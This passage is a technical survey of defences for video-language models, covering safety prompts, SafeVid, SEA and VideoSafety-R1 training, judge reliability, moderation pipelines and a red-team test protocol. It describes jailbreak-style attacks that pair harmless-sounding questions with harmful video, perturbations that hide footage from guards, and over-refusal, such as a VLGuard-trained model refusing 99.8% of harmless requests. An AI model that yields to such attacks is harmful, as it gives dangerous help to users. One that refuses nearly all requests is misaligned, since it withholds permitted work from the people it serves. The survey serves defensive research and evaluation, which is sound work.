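If a model already recognises the harm, an instruction might be enough to make it refuse. Zhang and colleagues wrote a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every request. It tells the model to examine both the video and the question, to treat any realistic chance of harm as harmful, and to "err on the side of refusing" when unsure. A second version adds eight examples, each with a video summary, a question and a safe answer. The table gives attack success rates for the harmless-sounding requests. The results with prompts cover half of the videos.

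| Model | No safety prompt | Safety prompt | Prompt and eight examples | Requests refused with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.1% | 2.35% | 0.12% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 0.28% | 0.32% | 26.2% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 36.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.1% | 2.15% | 0.08% | 98.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 47.8% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 55.2% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |

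The prompt alone reduced the average from 48.3% to 0.8%, and adding the examples reduced it to 0.09%. But the evaluation contains no harmless videos, and a system that refused every request would score 0%. The results for InternVideo2.5-8B with examples are exactly what such a system would produce. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B clearly behaved differently. In 73.5% of cases, it gave a safe answer instead of refusing.

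All eight examples show refusals, which may make a model even more cautious. They also come from Video-SafetyBench, one of the sources of the test videos, so the results for the prompt alone are more reliable evidence.

Milder prompts are less effective. When Liu and colleagues told InternVL2.5-78B to avoid harmful content, the success rate of attacks on their benchmark fell by 17.2%, the smallest relative drop among five datasets. Results on images also don't predict results on video. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports that AdaShield, a written instruction, reduced attack success against Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 20.5% to 7.3% on an image benchmark. In Kang and colleagues' video tests, AdaShield hardly helped the same model.

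### Turning videos into preference data

Training can show a model which of two answers is better, and a refusal need not be the better one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVID*, produced about 350,000 such comparisons for 12,377 videos, or roughly 28 per video, almost entirely with other AI models:

1. Choose videos from a large public collection and sort them into 30 kinds of scene, such as forests, laboratories and fighting games.
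2. Have three video-language models describe each video in detail. GPT-4 merges the descriptions, removes repetition and tries to remove invented details.
3. Give the merged description and the definition of one kind of failure, such as hate speech, to Gemini 2.0 Pro. It writes three questions likely to provoke that failure, then picks the best one.
4. Give the video and the question to LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a model with known safety weaknesses. Its answer becomes the rejected answer.
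5. Give GPT-4 the question, the description, the rejected answer and a set of safety guidelines. It writes the preferred answer.

Under the guidelines, the preferred answer should identify the risk, explain it and suggest a safer alternative where possible, rather than only refuse.

Some rejected answers may not have been harmful. LLaVA-NeXT-Video gave safe answers to 54% of the questions in a test set that the team built in a similar way. Unless a later step removed safe answers from the rejected set, many pairs would contain two safe answers, and the model would learn GPT-4's style from those pairs rather than when to refuse.

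### Direct preference optimisation

The team trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which adjusts the model directly from comparisons without training a separate model to score answers. It minimises

L = −E[log σ(β × (log(πθ(y_c|v,q) / π_ref(y_c|v,q)) − log(πθ(y_r|v,q) / π_ref(y_r|v,q))))]

Here v is the video, q the question, y_c the preferred answer and y_r the rejected one. πθ(y|v,q) is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer y, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to make the loss low.

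This example uses the clip of someone forcing open a parked car, with the question "How do I do what he is doing?" The rejected answer explains how. The preferred answer says that the clip appears to show a theft and suggests calling a locksmith if the user is locked out of their own car. The log probabilities below are invented.

| | Before training | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
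| Preferred answer | −120 | −115 | +5 |
| Rejected answer | −90 | −105 | −15 |

Before training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so both logarithms in the formula are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After training, the difference between the changes is 5 − (−15) = 20, which gives 2 when multiplied by 0.1. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the loss falls to 0.13.

The rejected answer is still far more probable than the preferred one, with a log-probability of −105 against −115. The DPO loss depends on how much the two answers' probabilities have changed since training began, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the safe answer is now the more probable one. Developers have to test the answers the model writes.

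### What SafeVid gained and lost

Wang and colleagues trained two models on 160 Nvidia A800 processors for one pass through the data. They left the vision encoder unchanged. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Test | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, before | After | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVidBench-Base: video, questions written by AI | 54.0% | 96.4% | 77.0% | 95.9% |
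| SafeVidBench-Challenge: video, questions disguised by people | 46.2% | 85.9% | 59.8% | 89.8% |
| MM-SafetyBench: images, hardest version | 42.0% | 74.3% | 68.2% | 81.9% |
| HarmEval: text | 74.7% | 94.0% | 86.2% | 94.6% |
| StrongReject: text attacks | 1.0% | 22.7% | 77.3% | 99.7% |

The gains on the first two tests are large, but the team built both tests with methods similar to those used to make the training data. Scores on the outside benchmarks also improved, but these benchmarks all use images or text, so they don't show whether the training carries over to other people's video tests.

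The models made much of their gain on the Base questions with 10% to 20% of the data. The remaining data improved results more on the disguised questions and the image benchmark than on the Base questions, so a small dataset could look adequate on an easy test.

The trained LLaVA-NeXT-Video also has a reported helpful rate of 100% on StrongReject. The published percentages are consistent with counting only the safe answers. Before training, 3 of 313 answers were safe, and 2 of those were helpful. After training, 71 were safe, and all 71 were helpful. The rate therefore shows that the model's safe answers contain useful guidance, but it doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

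The training caused some loss in ordinary video understanding, which Wang and colleagues call minimal. On a general benchmark, the average reasoning score fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 1.31 to 1.24 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The perception score rose from 0.98 to 1.11 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and fell from 1.31 to 1.27 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The perception averages include a score for resisting hallucination (claiming things that aren't in the video), which improved a lot in both models. If perception is a plain average of its four parts, the other three fell on average by about 6% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and 13% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An operator who needs fine visual detail should test for it separately.

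### Training without real videos

*SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids collecting videos for safety training. The language model receives a video only as vectors from an encoder, so if the right vectors can stand in for a video, an existing set of text examples is enough for the training.

Each example starts with a harmful text instruction and a safe answer. A language model removes the harmful phrase from the instruction and puts "this activity" or "this product" in its place. The method then encodes a blank video and adjusts the resulting vectors, called an embedding E, while the model itself stays frozen. It minimises

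L(E) = −½ × Σ log Pr(yₐ | xₐ, P(E))

where P is the projector that maps visual vectors into the language model's space. The sum covers two questions xₐ with fixed target answers yₐ. One asks what activity or product the video shows, and its target answer contains the removed phrase. The other asks about the visual style, which adds variety. When the model gives the target answers, the embedding can represent the missing video during safety training.

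For Qwen2-VL-7B, the search took about 20 seconds per example on one consumer graphics card, so all 3,000 examples would take about 17 hours. It reached its targets for 94% of examples. With a reworded question about the content, the model named the right content only 70% of the time, so some embeddings may work only with the exact wording that produced them.

The team compared this with ordinary text training, using both DPO and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the safe answers. Attack success is the average of four tests, one without video. MVBench measures ordinary video understanding.

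| Training of Qwen2-VL-7B | Attack success | MVBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 63.6 |
| Text, supervised | 8.7% | 61.9 |
| Text, DPO | 8.3% | 62.7 |
| Synthetic embeddings, supervised | 0.3% | 62.3 |
| Synthetic embeddings, DPO | 3.6% | 63.0 |

Text alone removed most of the harmful answers on this benchmark, and the embeddings removed most of the remainder. The size of the total gain is uncertain because Lu and colleagues give different starting scores for the same model in another table, averaging 34.5% instead of 52.7%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the results after training.

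On the same model and benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report 0.14% with their safety prompt alone, lower than either version of SEA. Neither comparison shows how many harmless requests the model would refuse. SEA's MVBench scores show that the model doesn't refuse everything, but they provide little evidence of how it handles borderline material such as surgery, boxing or news footage of a crime.

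### Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning

*From Evaluation to Defense* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes VideoSafety-R1, a three-stage training method that uses 46,000 examples based on real videos.

In the first, which uses 6,000 examples, the team adds one trainable vector to the end of the visual tokens and another to the end of the text tokens. From these "alarm tokens", the model must predict whether the video is harmful and whether the text is harmful. The loss is

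L = L_answer + λ₁ × L_video + λ₂ × L_text

where the first term covers the written answer, the other two cover the predictions, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. The second stage uses 15,000 examples to teach the model to write out its reasoning, a label for the video, a label for the text, and then an answer.

The last stage uses 25,000 examples and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same request. Each answer earns

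r = r_format + α × r_overlap + γ₁ × r_video + γ₂ × r_text

for correct formatting, overlap with the wording of a reference answer, and the two labels. When both labels are right, α drops to its minimum, which leaves the model freer to phrase its own answer. When either is wrong, α rises to its maximum and pulls the answer towards the reference. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage, (r − mean)/standard deviation, within its group. Four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3 have advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the last.

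When shown harmful videos with openly harmful questions, VideoLLaMA3-2B initially refused or answered safely 18.4% of the time. Supervised training with alarm tokens raised this to 83.1%, but raised the model's score on an image benchmark only from 30.1% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning then raised the video score to 89.5% and the image score to 89.2%. The video test comes from the same pool of material as the training data, so the image result is better evidence that the training generalizes.

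The loss in ordinary ability was small, averaging 0.66 percentage points over five video benchmarks.

### Excess refusals

Sun and colleagues also measured how often models refuse harmless requests, using 3,800 pairs of videos and questions. They compared several defences on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Defence | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 2.8% |
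| Self-Reminder, a prompt | 65.2% | 0.0% |
| MM-RLHF, image-based preference training | 72.5% | 6.6% |
| SPA-VL, image-based preference training | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| VideoSafety-R1 | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| VLGuard, supervised training on images | 100.0% | 99.8% |

VLGuard has the best safety score, but the trained model refuses almost everything, so it has no practical use. According to Lu and colleagues, its training data contain 2,000 harmful examples and 1,000 harmless ones, so making a third of the examples harmless did not prevent the excessive refusals. SEA uses the same proportions, so its supervised version needs to be tested on harmless but sensitive requests before anyone relies on its 0.3% attack success rate.

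SPA-VL gained 30 percentage points, compared with 38 for VideoSafety-R1, without using any training videos or refusing harmless requests. Image data are therefore a sensible place to start for a developer with a small budget. However, SPA-VL's answers to harmful requests were less helpful, averaging 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for VideoSafety-R1.

The same training can affect two models differently. VideoSafety-R1 lowered the refusal rate for harmless requests from 2.8% to 1.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but raised it from 0.7% to 13.4% on VideoLLaMA3-2B. Sun and colleagues consider the increase acceptable because the untrained model refuses 15.7% of the requests when it receives no video. This comparison favors the trained model, since a model without the video may have good reason not to answer a question about it.

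The next table brings the main routes together. The teams used different tests and judges, so the attack success rates can't rank the methods.

| Method and model | Data needed | Attack success, before and after | Harmless requests refused | Ordinary video ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVid, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 350,000 preference pairs | 40.2% → 10.2% (Challenge) | Not measured directly | Reasoning down 5%, perception down 3% |
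| SEA with DPO, Qwen2-VL-7B | 3,000 text examples | 52.7% → 3.6% | No figure in the main results | MVBench down 0.7 points |
| VideoSafety-R1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46,000 video examples | 42.7% → 4.6% | 2.8% → 1.0% | Down 0.66 points on average for VideoLLaMA3-2B |
| Safety prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 42.7% → 0.3% | No test reported | No test reported with the prompt |

VideoSafety-R1 has the most complete evidence of the four. A prompt takes the least effort to try and is easy to remove if it causes too many refusals.

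### What the training data leave out

GPT-4 writes SafeVid's preferred answers from a text description of the video, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may miss subtle visual and temporal details. For example, a description might say that a man's hand touches a stranger's coat pocket and that he is holding a wallet. If it omits the direction of the movement, GPT-4 can't determine whether he is taking the wallet or returning it, so it can't write the right preferred answer.

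The describing models can also miss harmful content. Cao and colleagues found that models of this kind often fail to report it even when it is plainly visible. If all three describers miss a violent inset in the corner of a cartoon, GPT-4 will write a preferred answer that omits it, and the training will reward the model for omitting it too. People could reduce this risk by writing the answers for a small set of videos whose meaning depends on motion or small details. SEA can teach a model even less about motion, because its embeddings represent a short phrase rather than real footage.

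VideoSafety-R1 trains on real videos, but its separate labels for video and text have a different weakness. If the car theft clip is labeled "harmful", pairing it with "What is happening here?" or "How do I do what he is doing?" produces the same two labels, because both questions look harmless as text. The model should answer only the first question, and it has to learn the difference from the written reasoning and reference answers. The main safety test uses openly harmful questions, so it doesn't show whether the model has learned this.

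Training also can't make a model react to a scene that frame sampling skipped. The benchmarks largely fail to reveal this problem. Video-SafetyBench normally supplies 16 frames from a ten-second clip, or one every 0.6 seconds. Sun and colleagues tested videos of up to six minutes, and VideoSafety-R1 kept VideoLLaMA3-2B's rate of safe answers between 89% and 91% at every length. But the questions were openly harmful, so the model could have refused from the text alone.

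### Judges with the same blind spots

All four teams used language models to judge the answers, and the choice of judge can greatly change the result. Liu and colleagues compared several judges with human labels. A keyword search wrongly flagged 46.4% of the safe answers and missed 0.7% of the harmful ones. Beaver-Dam, a specialised safety model, wrongly flagged 9.1% and missed 51.5%. If half of a model's answers were harmful, the measured attack success rate would be 73% with the keyword search and 29% with Beaver-Dam.

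A judge model may share the mistakes of the model it evaluates, or of the model that wrote the training data, if they come from the same family. GPT-4 wrote SafeVid's preferred answers and GPT-4o judged the results. Sun and colleagues used Qwen-Long to judge models that included Qwen2.5-VL. If GPT-4's preferred answers include a kind of dangerous advice that GPT-4o rates as safe, training will encourage that advice and the test won't detect it.

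The judge in *V-DEAL* is instructed to classify the text of the response, and its instructions mention neither the video nor the question. An answer such as "slide it into the gap and pull" can therefore look harmless even when the video shows a car being forced open. A judge needs the question, the answer and an accurate description of the video. People should also check a sample of the answers, including some that the judge passed.

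### Unseen attacks and commercial models

In the 2026 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues tested a visual attack that moves the harmful request into the video. VideoLLaMA3-2B gave safe answers 10.6% of the time before safety training and 95.7% after it, which is higher than the trained model's 89.5% on the ordinary test. This is encouraging, but the attack was not designed to defeat the trained model.

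Safety training protects less well against some other attacks. On the harder part of an image attack benchmark, Wang and colleagues reduced the attack success rate from 63.8% to 28.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and to 43.6% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video. The reported tests of SafeVid, SEA and VideoSafety-R1 also don't include video perturbations computed against the trained model, so they can't replace an adaptive test.

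Results for commercial models vary widely across outside benchmarks. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.8% of the openly harmful requests in Video-SafetyBench, 27.0% of those in Sun and colleagues' test and 44.7% of the questions in SafeVidBench-Base. The tests differ in videos, questions and judges, and GPT-4o is an old model, so none of these numbers is a good guide to current products.

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests. A score for harmful text or still images is not evidence about video. A buyer should look for results on harmless-sounding requests paired with harmful video, as well as the refusal rate for harmless requests, the number of frames used and the judge that scored the responses. If the card doesn't include these, the buyer can ask the developer or run the test.

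## Combining the defences and testing the result

No single defence covers all of altered pixels, unreported footage and harmful answers, so most operators will need several. How much another one helps depends on whether it addresses a problem the others leave open and whether it makes the same mistakes.

### Pixel defences and unreported footage

Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested whether defences against altered pixels also help when a model fails to report harmful footage. An input-level defence changes the pixels of frames the sampler has already selected, for example by compressing and restoring them. An observation-level attack leaves the harmful footage plainly visible to people but relies on the model losing it between the video file and the answer. The model can lose it through omission, where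 few or no harmful frames reach the model, or through suppression, where the harmful footage is in every sampled frame but the evidence disappears during processing.

The team tested all 825 combinations of eleven defences, five open video-language models, five attacks and three kinds of content (violence, crime and pornography). Each combination used 100 videos, with 32 frames sampled from each video. Ten of the defences, including ComDefend and Local Gradient Smoothing, work on single images, and the eleventh is VideoPure. The undefended model had missed every test video, so the score is the share that the model detected once a defence was added.

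On average, the defences recovered about 4% of the missed videos. The best combinations recovered around 40%, all of them for pornography, which is usually recognisable from a single frame. The average was 4.9% for omission and only 3.0% for suppression, even though suppression leaves evidence in every frame.

The choice of defence explained 3% of the variation in scores, and the choice of model explained 25%. More than half came from particular combinations of defence, model and content and from chance, so a defence may still help one model with one kind of content. VideoPure did no better than the image defences (3.4% against 4.2%). It relies on motion between neighbouring frames, but 32 frames from a two-minute video are almost four seconds apart, so they contain no continuous motion for it to use.

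To find out where the evidence was lost, the team removed token compression, the step that reduces the number of visual tokens. They then tested two of the stronger defences against the two suppression attacks. The table shows each model's average score in the main test and how many percentage points it gained or lost without compression.

| Model | Misses recovered, main test | Crime, change | Pornography, change | Violence, change |
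|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-32B | 8.2% | +17.0 | +14.8 | +6.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 7.9% | +4.8 | +28.0 | −4.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 2.4% | 0.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| ShareGPT4Video-8B | 2.0% | +0.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.1% | +6.5 | +6.8 | +0.2 |

Overall, removing compression raised the recovery rate from 4.8% to 11.0%. Compression therefore causes some of the misses, but the models still missed 89% of these videos without it. Zhu and colleagues also blame the way models combine pictures with text, but they did not test this separately.

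The recovery rates are low, and even they may overstate how well the defences work. The team counted refusals as detections and tested no harmless videos, so a defence that distorted the picture until the model refused to answer would have scored well. The models are also old, but a defence that only changes selected frames can't recover a scene that the sampler skipped, whichever model processes the frames.

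Pixel repair can also obscure evidence of harmful content. The team used an image encoder to measure how clearly the harmful content stood out before and after each defence. It stood out less after the defence in 20 of 22 comparisons, and VideoPure reduced the measure by 21% for omission and 29% for suppression. An operator who repairs frames should therefore run the content guard on both the original and repaired frames.

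### A two-stage example

In an illustrative example, a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A first screen that uses little compute detects 95% of harmful videos and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A slower second guard checks only the flagged videos, detecting 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. Its mistakes are independent of the first screen's, and it takes 3.9 seconds per video, as SafeWatch does.

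| Check | Videos checked | Harmful videos flagged | Harmless videos flagged | Precision | Machine-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 1,000,000 | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% | Not included |
| Second guard, after the first screen | 50,900 | 855 | 999 | 46% | 55 |
| Second guard alone | 1,000,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 1,083 |

The first screen reduces the second guard's work by 95%, although only 1.9% of its flags are correct and it misses 50 harmful videos. The second guard misses another 95, so the full system detects 85.5% of the harmful videos. The review team has 1,854 flagged videos to check each day, instead of the 50,900 it would have with the first screen alone.

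The machine-hours are an upper estimate, because Chen and colleagues timed SafeWatch from sending a request to receiving the response, and a machine that handles several requests at once would process more videos in the same time. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at ByteDance that writes moderation captions for 5.7 videos per second on one Nvidia H100 processor. At that speed, a million videos would take about 49 processor-hours, at a reported cost of about $180. A model built for throughput may therefore be cheap enough to run on every upload.

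Platforms already use staged systems. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first stage of a TikTok system filtered out 97.5% of traffic and cut computation to 1.5% of what running the large model on everything would require. In live tests, the number of automatic moderation actions rose by 41% and precision by 19%. But the offline tests used only videos that the first stage had sent to the second. The offline accuracy scores therefore don't measure how much harmful video the first stage discarded, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss some.

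Harmful uploads may also be more common than the example assumes. IT-Online reports that TikTok removed about 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly 0.5% of uploads, and reinstated 8.8 million. If 0.5% of the example's uploads were harmful, the same two guards would produce 4,275 correct flags and 995 false ones, and precision would rise from 46% to 81%.

A low share of mistakes among all uploads can hide poor precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The example system also wrongly flags just under 0.1% of all uploads, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. Meta's precision may well be much better, but readers can't tell from this figure alone.

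### When both guards make the same mistakes

The estimate of 999 false alarms assumes that the first screen and the second guard make independent errors on harmless videos, but both could easily flag some kinds of harmless video, such as boxing matches.

There is good evidence that language models that judge text share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each right 91% to 93% of the time. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The next table applies that factor to the example and shows the most overlap that the guards' error rates allow.

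| Overlap between mistakes | Harmful videos flagged by both | Harmless videos flagged by both | Precision | Harmful videos missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 855 | 999 | 46% | 5 |
| 7.7 times chance | 889 | 7,692 | 10% | 39 |
| Complete | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% | 50 |

Shared false alarms are the main problem. If the two stages' false alarms overlap completely, the first screen removes none of the second guard's false alarms and saves only computing time. Overlap does improve detection slightly, because some of the videos the second guard misses are ones the first screen had already missed.

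The last column matters when one guard backs up the other. An operator who let either guard flag a video would expect to miss 5 harmful videos a day, but could miss 50. A two-stage system has a different weakness, because attackers only have to get past one of the guards.

Buying the second guard from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that share a developer or base model, but also between more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge, and combining them in stages brought only small gains. Video guards could behave differently, so an operator has to measure how much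 their errors overlap.

The simplest way is to run a large set of harmless videos through the first screen and measure the second guard's false alarm rate on only the videos it flags. The 2% rate in the example is probably too low, even without any overlap. In tests by Nahin and colleagues, SafeWatch put about 9% of harmless AI-generated videos in a harmful category. At that rate, the example would produce about 4,600 false alarms and a precision of 16%.

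A slower stage can also raise more false alarms than a faster one. In that test, SafeLens's fast stage wrongly flagged 12.4% of the harmless videos, its slow stage 21.6%, and the two together 20.5%. The fast stage took 0.04 seconds, the slow stage 5.02 and the full system 1.76 on average. This implies that about a third of videos needed the slow stage, so the saving is much smaller than in the example, where only 5% of videos go on to the second guard.

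Missed videos are harder to count. The first screen passes 949,100 videos a day, including 50 harmful ones, so reviewers would have to watch about 19,000 randomly chosen videos to find one that is harmful. YouTube instead samples views and sends the videos to reviewers, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. This makes popular videos, where a miss does the most harm, more likely to be reviewed. An operator can also sample more heavily from videos that scored just below the first screen's threshold, as long as the final estimate corrects for the oversampling.

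### Tampering alarms and content alarms

In the example, the system acts only when both guards flag a video, which is reasonable because both check for harmful content. Requiring flags from both a tampering check and a content guard would be a serious mistake, because most harmful footage has not been tampered with.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 harmful, unaltered videos. A content guard with a 90% detection rate flags 900, and a tampering check with a 5% false alarm rate flags about 50 by mistake. If the system requires both alarms, it catches only about 45. It would also let through the altered video of the man waving, even after the tampering check had detected it.

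Blocking a video when either alarm sounds avoids these misses but produces more false alarms. If the alarms have false-alarm rates of 5% and 2% and their mistakes are independent, the system would block 6.9% of harmless uploads. It makes more sense to give each alarm its own response.

| Tampering alarm | Content alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pass the video |
| No | Yes | Apply the content policy |
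| Yes | No | Replace or repair the suspicious frames, check again, and hold the video if doubt remains |
| Yes | Yes | Apply the content policy and keep the original file for investigation |

The third row needs the most care because a perturbation that misleads the main model may also mislead the content guard. A "safe" verdict on a video with signs of tampering is therefore weaker evidence than usual.

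### Checks before and after the model

Checks that depend only on the upload should run before the video reaches the model. The tampering check comes first, before the platform recompresses the file. The content guard can then run once per upload, and the system can store the result. A guard that checks requests has to run again for each new question.

If the model can load more of the video while it works, the system must either screen each new group of frames before the model receives it or restrict the model to parts the guard has already checked.

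A guard placed after the model can judge whether the answer gives dangerous help. This catches cases where the request looked harmless and safety training failed. The guard needs the video and the question as well as the answer, for the same reason that a judge in a safety test does. A simple program can also compare any times in the answer with the length of the video and send answers with impossible times back for another check.

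If a guard checks an answer only once it is finished, the user must either wait for the check or read the answer before it is checked. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes ResponseGuard, a small guard for text and images that checks an answer each time the model completes a sentence. The system can then hold back only the newest sentence and stop the answer if the guard flags it. An operator would have to test this separately for video, because a sentence may look harmless without the scene it refers to.

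Checking the model's answer can't replace checking the video itself. If a compilation contains both cartoons and real violence, and the model describes only the cartoons, its answer is harmless and a guard that checks only the text will pass it.

### What changes with live video

A guard for live video has to work before the whole file is available, so the useful measure is exposure, the number of harmful frames that viewers see before the system intervenes. In their streaming tests, Cao and colleagues picked out suspicious pieces of AI-generated video with a score that takes little compute, then had a video model judge those pieces. This cut exposure from 46 frames to 2.35.

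Judging every piece cut exposure further, to 0.91 frames, but the model had to inspect 15 times as many frames in harmless streams. Selecting a similar number of pieces at random left an exposure of 37 frames, so the benefit of selection depended almost entirely on choosing the right pieces.

The low-compute score worked less well when a harmless stream turned harmful partway through. Exposure was 6.63 frames, compared with 1.48 when the model checked every piece. The score also came from the generator's internal state, which doesn't exist for camera footage. A camera operator would need another low-compute signal, and these results don't show how well one would work.

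A system can hold each segment of video until it has checked it for harmful content. Freeman (2025), in *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ*, removed only the offending segments and let playback resume afterwards. This delayed the stream by one group of pictures, a run of frames that are compressed together. Freeman tested this on strobe flashes, which are probably easier to detect than violence.

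A slower guard adds more delay and may fall behind. If a guard needs 3.9 seconds to judge each 2-second segment, one copy working on one segment at a time can't keep up with one stream. Two copies could, but viewers would see the video about six seconds late. SafeWatch's time is for longer videos, so it may be faster on short segments.

False alarms accumulate throughout a broadcast. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of 2-second segments would raise 18 false alarms an hour. In tests on streamed text, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) counted an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row. Under the same rule, a live video system would have to hold back two segments or let the first one through.

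Platforms make millions of these decisions. Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* reports that TikTok suspended 42.8 million live sessions worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. If only 1% of those suspensions were mistakes, TikTok would have wrongly interrupted about 4,700 broadcasts a day.

Live moderation also benefits from sound. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) argues for models that process the audio directly, because a transcript leaves out sounds other than speech. An off-camera gunshot, for example, may not appear in the frames or the transcript.

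### A test protocol

The order of these tests matters, because an error in an early step can make later results meaningless.

1. State what the attacker knows and controls, including the model, the guards, the frame positions and the number of attempts allowed. Otherwise readers may mistake protection against an uninformed attacker for general protection. AdvIT's adaptive test, for example, gave the attacker control of only one frame.

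2. Confirm that the guard and the model receive the same frames. Log the time and resolution of every frame at both points, and insert harmless marker clips to check the logs. This catches a guard that approves one set of frames while the model processes another. The tampering check is an exception, because it also needs the close neighbours of those frames.

3. Test each check alone on the problem it is meant to solve, with harmless videos for comparison. This exposes a check that contributes nothing or flags everything. For a video guard, include shuffled copies of clips in which the harm depends on the order of events. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao and colleagues found that X-CLIP, a model that matches video with text, was no better than chance at telling real clips from shuffled copies, with an AUC of 49.9%. A detector that used frame order reached 74% on a separate set of harmful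 clips and their shuffled copies.

4. Test the whole system against an adaptive attacker who can try repeatedly. Checks that work separately can leave gaps when combined, and a single attempt can make a system look safer than it is. In the streaming tests, repeated attempts raised total exposure from 2.53 to 8.28 frames. Keep the final test separate from any tuning. Cao and colleagues show that reporting a search's best result on the same random seed used to select it turned a success rate of 7.5% into an apparent 46.7%. Choosing a defence's threshold on its own test videos can flatter the defence in a similar way.

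5. Add cuts, flashes, fast motion, several levels of compression and long videos. This catches thresholds that work only on short, clean clips. Compression needs its own test because it can remove a perturbation before the check runs, or leave patterns that the check mistakes for tampering. For long videos, place short segments at random moments and report the detection rate for each video length.

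6. Report false alarms per video and per hour, delay, cost and any loss of ordinary accuracy. Without these numbers, a system that blocks nearly everything can look excellent. Give the delay for the slowest videos as well as the average, since SafeLens averages 1.76 seconds but takes more than five whenever it needs the slow stage.

The harmless test set has to be large enough to support the claimed false-alarm rate. If a system raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent harmless videos, an operator can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.1%. At a million uploads a day, a 0.1% rate would still mean about 1,000 false alarms daily.

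People should label at least part of the test set, because a guard that helps produce the labels will tend to agree with them. In the streaming study, the video model that served as a guard also helped label the harmful frames. When Cao and colleagues relabelled the streams with SafeWatch, measured exposure fell from 46 to 29 frames without a defence and from 2.35 to 0.66 with the selective check. On a smaller set of streams labelled by people, exposure was 48.6 frames without a defence and 3.1 with the check. The selective check greatly reduced exposure under all three sets of labels, but the remaining exposure varied almost fivefold.
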